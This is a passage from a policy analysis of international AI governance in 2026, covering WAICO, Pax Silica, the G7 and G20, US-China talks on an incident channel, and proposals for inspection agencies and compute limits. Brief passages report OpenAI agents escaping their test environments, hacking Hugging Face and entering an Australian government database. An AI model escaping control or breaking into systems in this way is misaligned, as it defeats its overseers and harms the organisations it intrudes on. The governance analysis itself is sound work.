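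Russia and five other former Soviet republics signed on to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on the first day (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan signed too. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia, followed at the end of July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. The United States, Britain and France have not joined.

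Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, the same limit that a June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution set for the two UN bodies. It is meant to train people, match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, coordinate rules and technical standards, support open-source development, and promote convergence with the UN's work. Its listed functions do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting what members may build.

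The voting rules are generous to smaller members. All members sit on WAICO's Council, which tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members present. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 votes would be enough. Unlike in the Security Council, China has no veto under this procedure, but it will have influence because it hosts the organisation and many other members want its technology.

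The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Magliveras fears that WAICO could start work with three members and make decisions with a single vote. Decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so this could happen only if one of the two members needed for a quorum abstained. But the broader worry is reasonable, because the agreement leaves the chairperson's powers and much else to rules that the Council has yet to write, and the first few states to ratify could write them before most signatories have a vote.

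WAICO's members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into contribution classes. WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort its purposes. It could therefore have a steadier income than the Global Dialogue, though those conditions would not prevent a Chinese AI company from becoming a large donor.

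Chinese officials present WAICO as a support for the UN. Guterres attended the signing, and the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference held afterward backed the Dialogue and the Panel by name (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). The statement also urged leading AI companies to develop frontier models with prudence and called for global emergency response mechanisms. It gave WAICO the narrower task of helping developing countries catch up. In October, a foreign ministry spokesman invited more countries to join WAICO in response to a question about capacity-building (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, 2026).

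Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt binding rules on AI, which the UN would find hard to ignore. That seems unlikely to happen soon, because most members joined for training and technology and would have little reason to accept obligations that didn't apply to any American developer.

Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues convened in July said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with the ten African countries among the first signatories. Their main criticism, about commitments, has more force because the agreement describes functions but promises no one a particular amount of money, computing power or training.

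### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten new partners joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The new partners included the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Britain has also signed. France did not join individually in June, so its clearest link is through the European Union.

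At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a broader statement on what they called an AI opportunity partnership, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI. The number of signatories is close to WAICO's membership in November, but WAICO's members will owe annual contributions once they ratify, while a government can sign the statement and do nothing further.

In July the State Department invited applications for Pax Silica grants of $1 million to $50 million to build a system that certifies where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. It will begin with Panama's ports. This is a trade programme, but a treaty that relied on counting chips would also need trustworthy records of where they went. Officials who run the system would learn how to keep such records. For now, though, only the American side would hold the records, so China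 would have no reason to trust them.

Several of the experts in the July discussion wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it has published no framework or plan. Some also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two blocs. Kazakhstan has not treated it as one, joining Pax Silica in late June and signing WAICO's agreement three weeks later. It has minerals to sell and little computing power of its own, so it has good reason to belong to both.

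### The G7, the testing institutes and the G20

The United States, Britain and France also belong to the Group of Seven, or G7. France chaired it in 2026 and invited the heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, to a working lunch with the leaders at Évian in June. The leaders adopted nine declarations. In one, they called for a safer digital space for children, with AI systems suited to the user's age and joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

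Other talks at Évian covered AI supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers to report how they manage risks, even though ministers had updated it a month earlier. China and Russia were not at the talks, so they cannot have caused the omission.

National institutes that test AI models do more practical work. Ten of them, including those of the United States, Britain, France, Japan and Kenya, formed an international network in November 2024. China and Russia are not members. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which suits the Trump administration better. The American institute has agreements with five leading developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic), and no UN body has comparable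 access to frontier models.

The institutes would be an obvious source of methods for a wider agreement, but their access to models depends on companies and national politics, and China is building its own arrangements. Trump's order on early access to new models gave the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, and only a consultative role to the agency that houses the American institute. At the ITU's Geneva summit in July, a Chinese state research academy launched an international initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models. If the two efforts diverge, each side may reject the other's test results.

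The G20, which includes all five permanent members, works by consensus. The Trump administration wants the group to stay out of AI regulation. In September 2026, when the United States chaired the G20, the group's text on AI covered only industry and productivity. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham intends to use the position to negotiate the Manchester Compact, which would cover beneficial uses of AI as well as human control, disclosure and independent checks. He also plans to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

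Incident disclosure probably has the best chance of surviving the negotiation, since Washington and Beijing already have a narrow bilateral deal on incidents. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He added that the administration had not yet decided how to do so. Independent checks are much less likely to survive, since neither the United States nor China has offered to accept them.

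Britain could publish a stronger text without American support. South Africa did something similar in November 2025, when it hosted the G20 summit and leaders adopted a declaration that the absent United States opposed. The United States then took over the G20 presidency and excluded South Africa for the year. Britain would risk more, having just agreed an AI defence partnership with the United States. A compact on human control of AI would also have limited effect without the United States, which has most of the world's computing power.

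| Body | Permanent members taking part | Main work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Open to experts from every country; US opposed the appointments | One report a year, without recommendations | First report published; three-year mandate |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all five; US sent an adviser | Two days of discussion a year | One more session authorised, in May 2027 |
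| WAICO | China and Russia | Training, technology and standards for civilian AI | 38 founding members; needs three ratifications |
| Pax Silica | US and UK; France through the EU | Supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | 24 signatories; non-binding |
| G7 | US, UK and France | Leaders' declarations and voluntary reporting | Agreed on protecting children |
| Network of testing institutes | US, UK and France | Methods for testing models | Access depends largely on agreements with companies |
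| G20 | All five | Economic cooperation, by consensus | UK to propose the Manchester Compact in 2027 |

### Do overlapping bodies help or hinder a universal one?

The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor studied a similar patchwork in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They used "regime complex" for a set of loosely linked institutions that deal with the same subject and have no single head. It lies between one comprehensive system of rules and a collection of unconnected bodies. AI meets the three conditions under which, in their account, such a complex tends to form: states' interests differ widely, governments are unsure what an agreement would cost them, and bargaining over several issues at once is hard.

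Keohane and Victor argued that a regime complex, which has no single body in charge, can be more flexible than one large treaty because groups of states can move at different speeds and change their rules as they learn. They also warned that a complex may contain contradictory rules, leave nobody accountable, or let powerful states choose whichever forum suits them.

On their terms, the AI bodies complement one another fairly well where they do different jobs. The Panel reviews research, the institutes test models, WAICO offers training and Pax Silica deals with chips. They fit together less well on technical standards, where WAICO, the ITU, the European Union and the American export programme could all promote different ones. The mismatch would mainly burden countries that buy from several suppliers.

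The number of bodies also favours governments with large staffs. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. A small foreign ministry cannot follow even a tenth of them, let alone send experts. Some countries struggle to attend at all. Richardson reported that African representatives in Geneva complained that their experts were often refused visas for global meetings.

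The comparison with climate change is less encouraging on another point, because the AI bodies have neither a shared treaty like the nearly universal one that states have had on climate since 1992 nor an agreed measure of danger comparable to tonnes of emissions. One expert in the July discussion said the UN could act as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating the other bodies without making new rules. That is probably the most it can do at present, and it would have to do it mainly through a forum that meets for two days a year.

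The coalitions are mostly a result of the disagreement, and they came too late to explain the weakness of the universal body. The United States rejected central control of AI in September 2025, before Pax Silica existed and almost a year before anyone signed WAICO's agreement. If both coalitions closed tomorrow, Washington would still oppose a UN regulator and Beijing would still not have offered to open its laboratories. The coalitions may become a cause of the disagreement later, once they have staff, budgets and members who would lose something if a universal body took over their work.

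### The bank that Britain and France joined

Western governments have joined a Chinese-led organisation before. President Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013. The Obama administration urged allies to stay out, partly because it feared that the bank would have looser lending standards than the World Bank. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join anyway, and an American official complained to the Financial Times of Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy followed within days. The bank had 57 founding members, including every permanent member of the Security Council except the United States.

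The bank has complemented the older institutions more than it has undercut them. It financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it put its business with Russia and Belarus on hold, although Russia was one of its largest shareholders and China opposed sanctions.

Some of the evidence is unfavourable. China has about 26% of the votes at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, enough to block the major decisions that need a three-quarters majority. Canada suspended its dealings with the bank in 2023 after a Canadian executive resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this.

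The precedent is good evidence that a Chinese-led body can coexist with universal ones, but much weaker evidence that Britain or France will join WAICO. In 2015 Britain and France bought shares in a bank with $100 billion of capital, hoping for contracts and better relations with Beijing. WAICO is designed mainly to help countries that lack AI capacity, so they would be expected to give more than they received. They could also judge the bank against decades of practice in development lending, which AI has no equivalent of. And a bank can finance roads without American money, but an AI organisation without the United States as a member has no say over most frontier models.

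In 2015, British ministers said that Britain could influence the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's standards better as a founding member than from outside. The same argument applies to WAICO. Its Council has yet to write its rules of procedure, and any state may apply to join, so a European government that wanted to shape the organisation would have the most influence now. It would need to consider the American reaction more carefully than Britain did. In 2015 Washington could do little but complain, but it now decides which countries can buy the best chips, and in the summer of 2026 it held up the release of an American frontier model.

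## Can Washington and Beijing reach agreements that others later join?

The United States and China have bargained over AI outside the UN, WAICO and Pax Silica on and off since November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco that their governments should hold talks. So far they have produced a few short statements, a dialogue and a plan for an alert channel, none of which includes a procedure for a third country to join.

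### What they agreed, and by whose account

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no projects, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks drifted into politics and trade because Washington had sent technical experts while Beijing had sent political and foreign policy officials. The second round did not go ahead as planned after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026).

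Biden and Xi achieved more at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments later repeated this to the Security Council. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his promise conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, so their officials only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

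Talks revived in 2026 largely because of one American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access and Amodei refused.

On 19 May, days after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not yet formally announced it, but that Trump and Bessent had both discussed it in interviews. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to agree on any with a competitor.

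The two governments assigned talks on AI to their trade negotiators. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trade teams meet often, which helps a dialogue continue. But the arrangement means that AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs and chips, and either side may be tempted to make concessions on one in exchange for gains on another.

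Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue for the two countries to discuss the technology's "risks and benefits". The next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The two countries had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

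China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical, except that it calls the technology AI throughout and schedules the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China left that off its list. This difference is harmless in a press release but would matter in a treaty, because most people outside the Trump administration use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense.

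Neither government defined an "incident". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The published texts contain no such threshold. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

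Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military decisions. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

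The reported understanding on military AI comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes two versions of his account, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and another that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

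Under the narrower version, a general could order an offensive and then let machines choose every target. Under the broader one, an officer who approved a hundred targets in a minute would still be "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice. If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. But both governments reported the Lima statement, while the evidence for this one is an American official's summary.

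| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks; raised misuse of AI | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks; objected to restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Interviews only: a protocol on best practices | A government-to-government AI dialogue |
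| Washington, September 2026 | SI Dialogue; channel for SI incidents | AI Dialogue; channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken only: humans involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The dialogue has met at least once, by China's count. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion at the September trade talks as the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their economic consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments called the November session the "next exchange" in their September texts, which fits China's count.

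It is less clear whether the November session took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks. Neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting there nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the session.

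There is no public sign yet that the channel works. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Separately, the two militaries have yet to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which they agreed in September to do "as soon as possible".

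### The case for starting with two

Berkowitz noted that the channel has reminded some people of the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline was a pair of teleprinters. American and Soviet officials signed a short memorandum in Geneva in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the link opened that August. They chose text over speech to avoid mishearing interpreters and to give leaders time to think.

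The hotline needed no inspectors, international body or US Senate vote. It proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken them for the start of an American intervention.

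Governments may need similar explanations about AI. The Fudan scholars argue that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, officials will struggle to tell a malfunction from an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would first ask whether Washington had ordered it. An early warning from Washington, with enough technical detail to help the company shut the model out, would be useful even to officials who doubted the explanation.

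Two governments can also reach an agreement more quickly than 193, and the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI supercomputers. Fudan University therefore recommends that the two powers handle crises, miscalculation and misuse while multilateral bodies work on inclusive governance. A bilateral deal would not displace an imminent UN regulator, since Washington already rejects one.

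Cold War agreements between two powers did spread to other countries. France set up its own direct line to Moscow in 1966, and Britain followed in 1967. The superpowers also submitted matching drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. In 1971 Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. France made a similar agreement with the Soviet Union in 1976, and Britain did in 1977.

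One agreement between the United States and China spread even faster. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. Britain and China made the same promise the following month, and the G20 endorsed the principle in November. Three years later, American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. Other governments had adopted the wording easily because it required little of them, but none could enforce it against China.

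An AI alert channel is also harder to run than the 1963 hotline. Leaders could use the hotline whenever they wished, so nobody had to define what it was for. An AI alert requires a company to notice a problem and tell its own government, and officials must then decide to tell a rival. The company may stay quiet to protect its reputation, and the government may not want to reveal what its best models can do or how badly it supervises them.

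OpenAI's escaped agents, which hacked Hugging Face, are a useful test case. Bessent blamed the company's management and said that AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, according to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also listed runaway agents among the main risks on which he wanted a common understanding with China. But neither government has said whether such an incident would require an alert, or whether it would matter that no Chinese system was the target.

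China's record with crisis lines is another reason for caution. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often suspended military contacts when relations worsened, which is when a crisis line would be most useful.

### The case against leaving it to two

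One objection to bilateral deals is that they may replace universal rules. American officials have come close to saying they want this. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that Washington was committed to dialogue on superintelligence but rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" for it, Stan reported. He accepts the dialogue partly because it leads no further. China, which still calls the UN the main channel, might agree to widen a deal that the United States wanted to keep bilateral.

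Excluding other countries matters more for some agreements than for others. Washington and Beijing can run a crisis line without Russia, as Washington and Moscow ran theirs without China. But Russia's army would be free to ignore a US-China understanding on military AI, even though Russia has little AI computing power. American or Chinese generals who expect to face Russian autonomous weapons may be reluctant to keep humans involved in decisions made by their own weapons.

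An incident may also affect a country outside the arrangement. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, the incident involved an American company and the Australian government, so Australia would have learned nothing through a channel between Washington and Beijing. It would have needed to hear from the United States some other way, and a country with weaker ties to Washington might not hear at all.

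Developing countries have most at stake if the talks turn to open-weight models. Before the Beijing summit, the two sides were considering talks on failures of frontier models, uncontrolled behaviour by autonomous weapons, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-weight models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Fudan scholars cite. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to stop releasing their most capable open models might make such attacks harder. But it would also cut off the models that many poorer countries use because they cannot afford the alternatives, and those countries would have had no say in the decision.

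MacCarthy and Schonander warn American negotiators against pressing China to restrict its open models, mainly because Beijing would suspect Washington of trying to hold back Chinese industry. That makes an early deal of this kind unlikely, but the objection would remain if both governments became frightened enough to make one. The superpowers' nuclear bargain also put most of the new obligations on other states.

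The agreements are fragile because they depend heavily on individual leaders. The Geneva dialogue lapsed when the American presidency changed hands, and two years passed before Trump and Xi agreed to start another. Fudan University also expects American political divisions and disagreements between agencies to make the results of any summit harder to carry out. A dialogue between two governments ends when either stops attending. A president can also withdraw from a treaty, but a treaty with many parties can continue without the United States, as the Paris climate agreement did.

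The 1963 hotline survived many changes of leadership, partly because operators on both sides tested it every hour, whatever the state of relations. An AI channel with permanent staff and regular tests would have a better chance of outlasting Trump and Xi than one that their trade negotiators revive before each summit.

These objections apply much more strongly to an agreement on who may have AI than to an alert system. Other countries lose nothing if Washington warns Beijing about an escaped model, but they could lose a great deal if the two governments decided between themselves which models the rest of the world may download.

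### A technical exchange or limits on frontier AI?

American specialists disagree about what the talks should try to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange between technical experts, with no bargaining. The experts would share methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

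The idea of "parallel" action comes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Washington and Beijing would each adopt the safety measures they thought wise, without waiting for the other to do the same. They would keep export controls off the agenda and would not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks one goal should be agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also wants tighter chip controls to keep the United States as far ahead as possible. He sees no contradiction, because he expects China to have its own reasons to cooperate on safety. But Chinese officials may find it hard to accept both the chip controls and a safety agreement, since each would slow China's AI development.

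Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doubts that the dialogue will produce arms control but thinks it could lead to a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too much to reasonably hope for in the next phase. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents, which is part of what Triolo had in mind, but they published no red lines.

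Bessent's description in November was closest to the modest version. He expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Parallel action works for measures that a government would take anyway. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons protects Americans whether or not China tests its own models, so the two countries can exchange testing methods and both become safer without promising anything. But a country that limited training alone would lose ground to its rival, so each government would want the other to be bound by the same limit and would want to check that it complied.

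MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions might come later, once technical contact has restored some trust. This order is sensible if there is time, but people who expect AI to start improving itself within a year or two have reason to think it is too slow. Still, a technical exchange can begin with a few officials, whereas neither government can yet check how the other uses its chips. Starting with the exchange does little harm as long as it does not become an excuse to put off harder talks.

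Some American hawks also object to dialogue, which they think China uses to buy time to catch up, according to the Fudan scholars' survey of the debate. It also cites the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute, which finds such talks heavy on process and light on substance. The record since Geneva gives some support to the complaint about substance. It gives less support to the claim that China gained time, because Washington tightened its chip controls before and after the talks.

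### Signs that a deal is widening

A shared definition of an AI incident would be the clearest early sign. It might cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control and enters outside networks, the theft of a frontier model, and a malfunction in a military system that another country could mistake for an attack. It would also need to specify how serious an incident must be to require a warning, and how soon the warning must be given. Even a secret definition would help Washington and Beijing, but if they published it, other governments could put it into their own laws or agreements without asking either of them. Britain could use it in the Manchester Compact, and the UN's Global Dialogue could use it for the compatible incident reports that Costa Rica has proposed.

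Another sign would be a third country connecting to the channel or copying it. Britain and France would be natural candidates, as they were in the 1960s. A rule that Washington and Beijing must pass on a warning to any country an escaped model has reached would also be a sign, and would have helped Australia.

MacCarthy and Schonander hope that the talks could grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries, with no power to regulate. They cite the network of AI testing institutes as a model and regret that it excludes China. The bilateral exchange would begin to widen if China joined that network, or if Chinese and American experts published a common test that the other institutes then used.

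On military AI, the two governments could write down what Bessent described and invite others to sign. They would first have to settle a difference, since the United States voted against the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and China did not. A text that both supported at the UN would be far stronger evidence of agreement than another spoken account. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could immediately present a short written statement on human control to the other members.

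## Which kinds of treaty or agency could survive the disagreement?

A joint statement by Trump and Xi would not bind other countries or provide for inspectors. Since 2023, company heads, scholars and UN officials have proposed going further, with ideas ranging from an agency that could enter large data centres to a ban on a single use of AI. Whether any of these proposals could survive the permanent members' disagreement depends on whose consent it needs, what would be checked, which permanent member objects and why, and what would be lost if that member stayed out.

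### Where the idea of an agency came from

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman and two colleagues, argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. This international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. Companies would first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then require them.

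The three wanted smaller models to stay free of licences and audits. They also wanted each country to decide what an AI may say, which would give democracies one less reason to fear a body that included China.

Secretary-General Guterres took up the idea in June 2023, saying he would favour an AI agency inspired by the nuclear one but that "only member states can create it", Global News reported. He then appointed an advisory body of experts, whose final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published in September 2024. The experts concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and they found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation. They recommended a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue a year later.

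The experts did list developments that could justify an agency, including signs of superintelligence, the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, and systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. They warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge.

By that standard the case is stronger than it was in 2024. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026. Two months later Amodei told the Security Council that within one or two years, perhaps less, AI could become what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*. The escape and the forecast are both the kind of warning the experts had in mind, though one escape does not prove that such systems are uncontainable, and the forecast may be wrong.

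In November 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight and for AI companies to be held accountable. According to Xinhua, he argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. But governments did this in very different ways. National regulators approve medicines, national aviation authorities apply internationally agreed standards, and only nuclear energy has a global inspectorate. A government could therefore support Guterres's framework and still oppose an agency.

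### A universal inspection agency

The most ambitious design would cover every country with large data centres and limit what anyone may train. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call their version a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would set a ceiling on the computing power used in a training run. Chips would stop working at the ceiling or need a licence to continue. A global registry would record who held the chips, and states would control the number produced. Experts would lower the ceiling whenever tests showed that developers could get the same performance from less computing power.

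Al Ramiah and colleagues set out what a pause would require without assuming that governments want one. Ansari found that the chips that would be used to enforce a pause do not exist yet, so a first version of the agency could only count chips and visit data centres.

Any group of states could found the agency by treaty, but it could not do its job without both the United States and China. The United States objects most strongly, because it rejects any new global structure that might slow its companies. Russia wants each state to supervise its own AI, and China has not offered to admit inspectors. The agency would miss most of the world's AI computing power if the United States stayed out, but very little if Russia did.

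The founders of an AI treaty would have to decide whether it could take effect without the United States and China. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 specific countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, so it is still not in force after thirty years. Its monitoring stations have operated anyway, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agency could likewise train inspectors and develop methods before its treaty took effect. But its inspectors would need access to the buildings they inspect, whereas the nuclear stations can detect an explosion from another continent.

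### A two-tier bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the rest accepted inspection in return for peaceful technology. In an AI version, the countries that already build frontier models would keep building them but promise not to hand the most dangerous ones to others. Other countries would forgo frontier training and let inspectors check their large data centres. In exchange, they would get computing power, training and access to models for civilian use.

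This suits Washington and Beijing better than a universal agency because it would keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories. It is much less attractive to the other three permanent members. The cutoff date in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty put all five in the privileged group. A cutoff based on today's computing power would leave out France, Britain and Russia, along with countries that have no AI industry. France, which has its own developer in Mistral, would have good reason to refuse. Russia complained in 2024 that the United States was designing rules that would exempt some states, and this arrangement would write such an exemption into the treaty.

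Negotiators could lower the threshold until all five qualified, but they would then have to explain to India, Japan and the Gulf states why those countries did not qualify.

A two-tier treaty poses a different problem for China, which tells developing countries that everyone has an equal right to develop AI. Accepting a privileged place would contradict that. China once denounced the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as unjust and later joined it as one of the five states allowed nuclear weapons, so it might compromise again. But poor countries would give up more under an AI treaty than they did under the nuclear one. They could renounce nuclear weapons and still build nuclear power stations, whereas a limit on large-scale training might affect much of their future industry.

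The bargain would fail if China stayed out, because anyone could still download Chinese models. If France or Britain stayed out, the leading powers would lose an ally's support, but the treaty's coverage would shrink only a little. Even if every country joined, inspectors would spend their time in countries with little of the world's computing power. The treaty might keep dangerous models from terrorists and small states, but it would do nothing about an American or Chinese laboratory that lost control of its own models.

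### An agency of American allies

In a paper written in September 2024 and posted online in 2025, Belfield proposes an agency that could start without China. National regulators would first require developers to give notice of very large training runs, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them before release. An International AI Agency would then turn these rules into common safeguards and check that members applied them. It would also promote research and share the benefits, much as the nuclear agency does.

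The agency would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes. Its staff would first compare what companies had promised with what they had published, then move on to remote checks, and try inspecting data centres last.

Belfield adds an incentive, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Few governments would need to agree, because the supply chain depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A chip registry could start with reports from only six companies. Buyers could not get around the restrictions by stockpiling, because each generation of chips becomes outdated within a few years at most. The agreement would have little effect on ordinary trade, since it would cover less than 1% of all high-end chips.

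He sees the advantage of including China, since no member could then gain by ignoring the rules. He still expects China to be left out because of the general antagonism between Washington and Beijing, China's objections to the export controls, and fear among the United States and its allies that Chinese participants would spy on them. He points out that his plan would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards, which the present controls do not allow. Beijing might see the offer as similar to the Baruch Plan, in which a rival with a large lead asked to inspect first and promised concessions later.

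Belfield acknowledges other drawbacks. The agreement would increase the incentive to smuggle chips or make rival ones, and would invite the complaint that it divides the world into those who may have AI and those who may not. Gulf states that buy many chips might resent the conditions.

Taiwan raises a legal problem because few governments recognise it as a state and most treaties are closed to it. International nuclear inspectors work there under arrangements that involve the United States, so negotiators could probably work around the problem despite Chinese protests.

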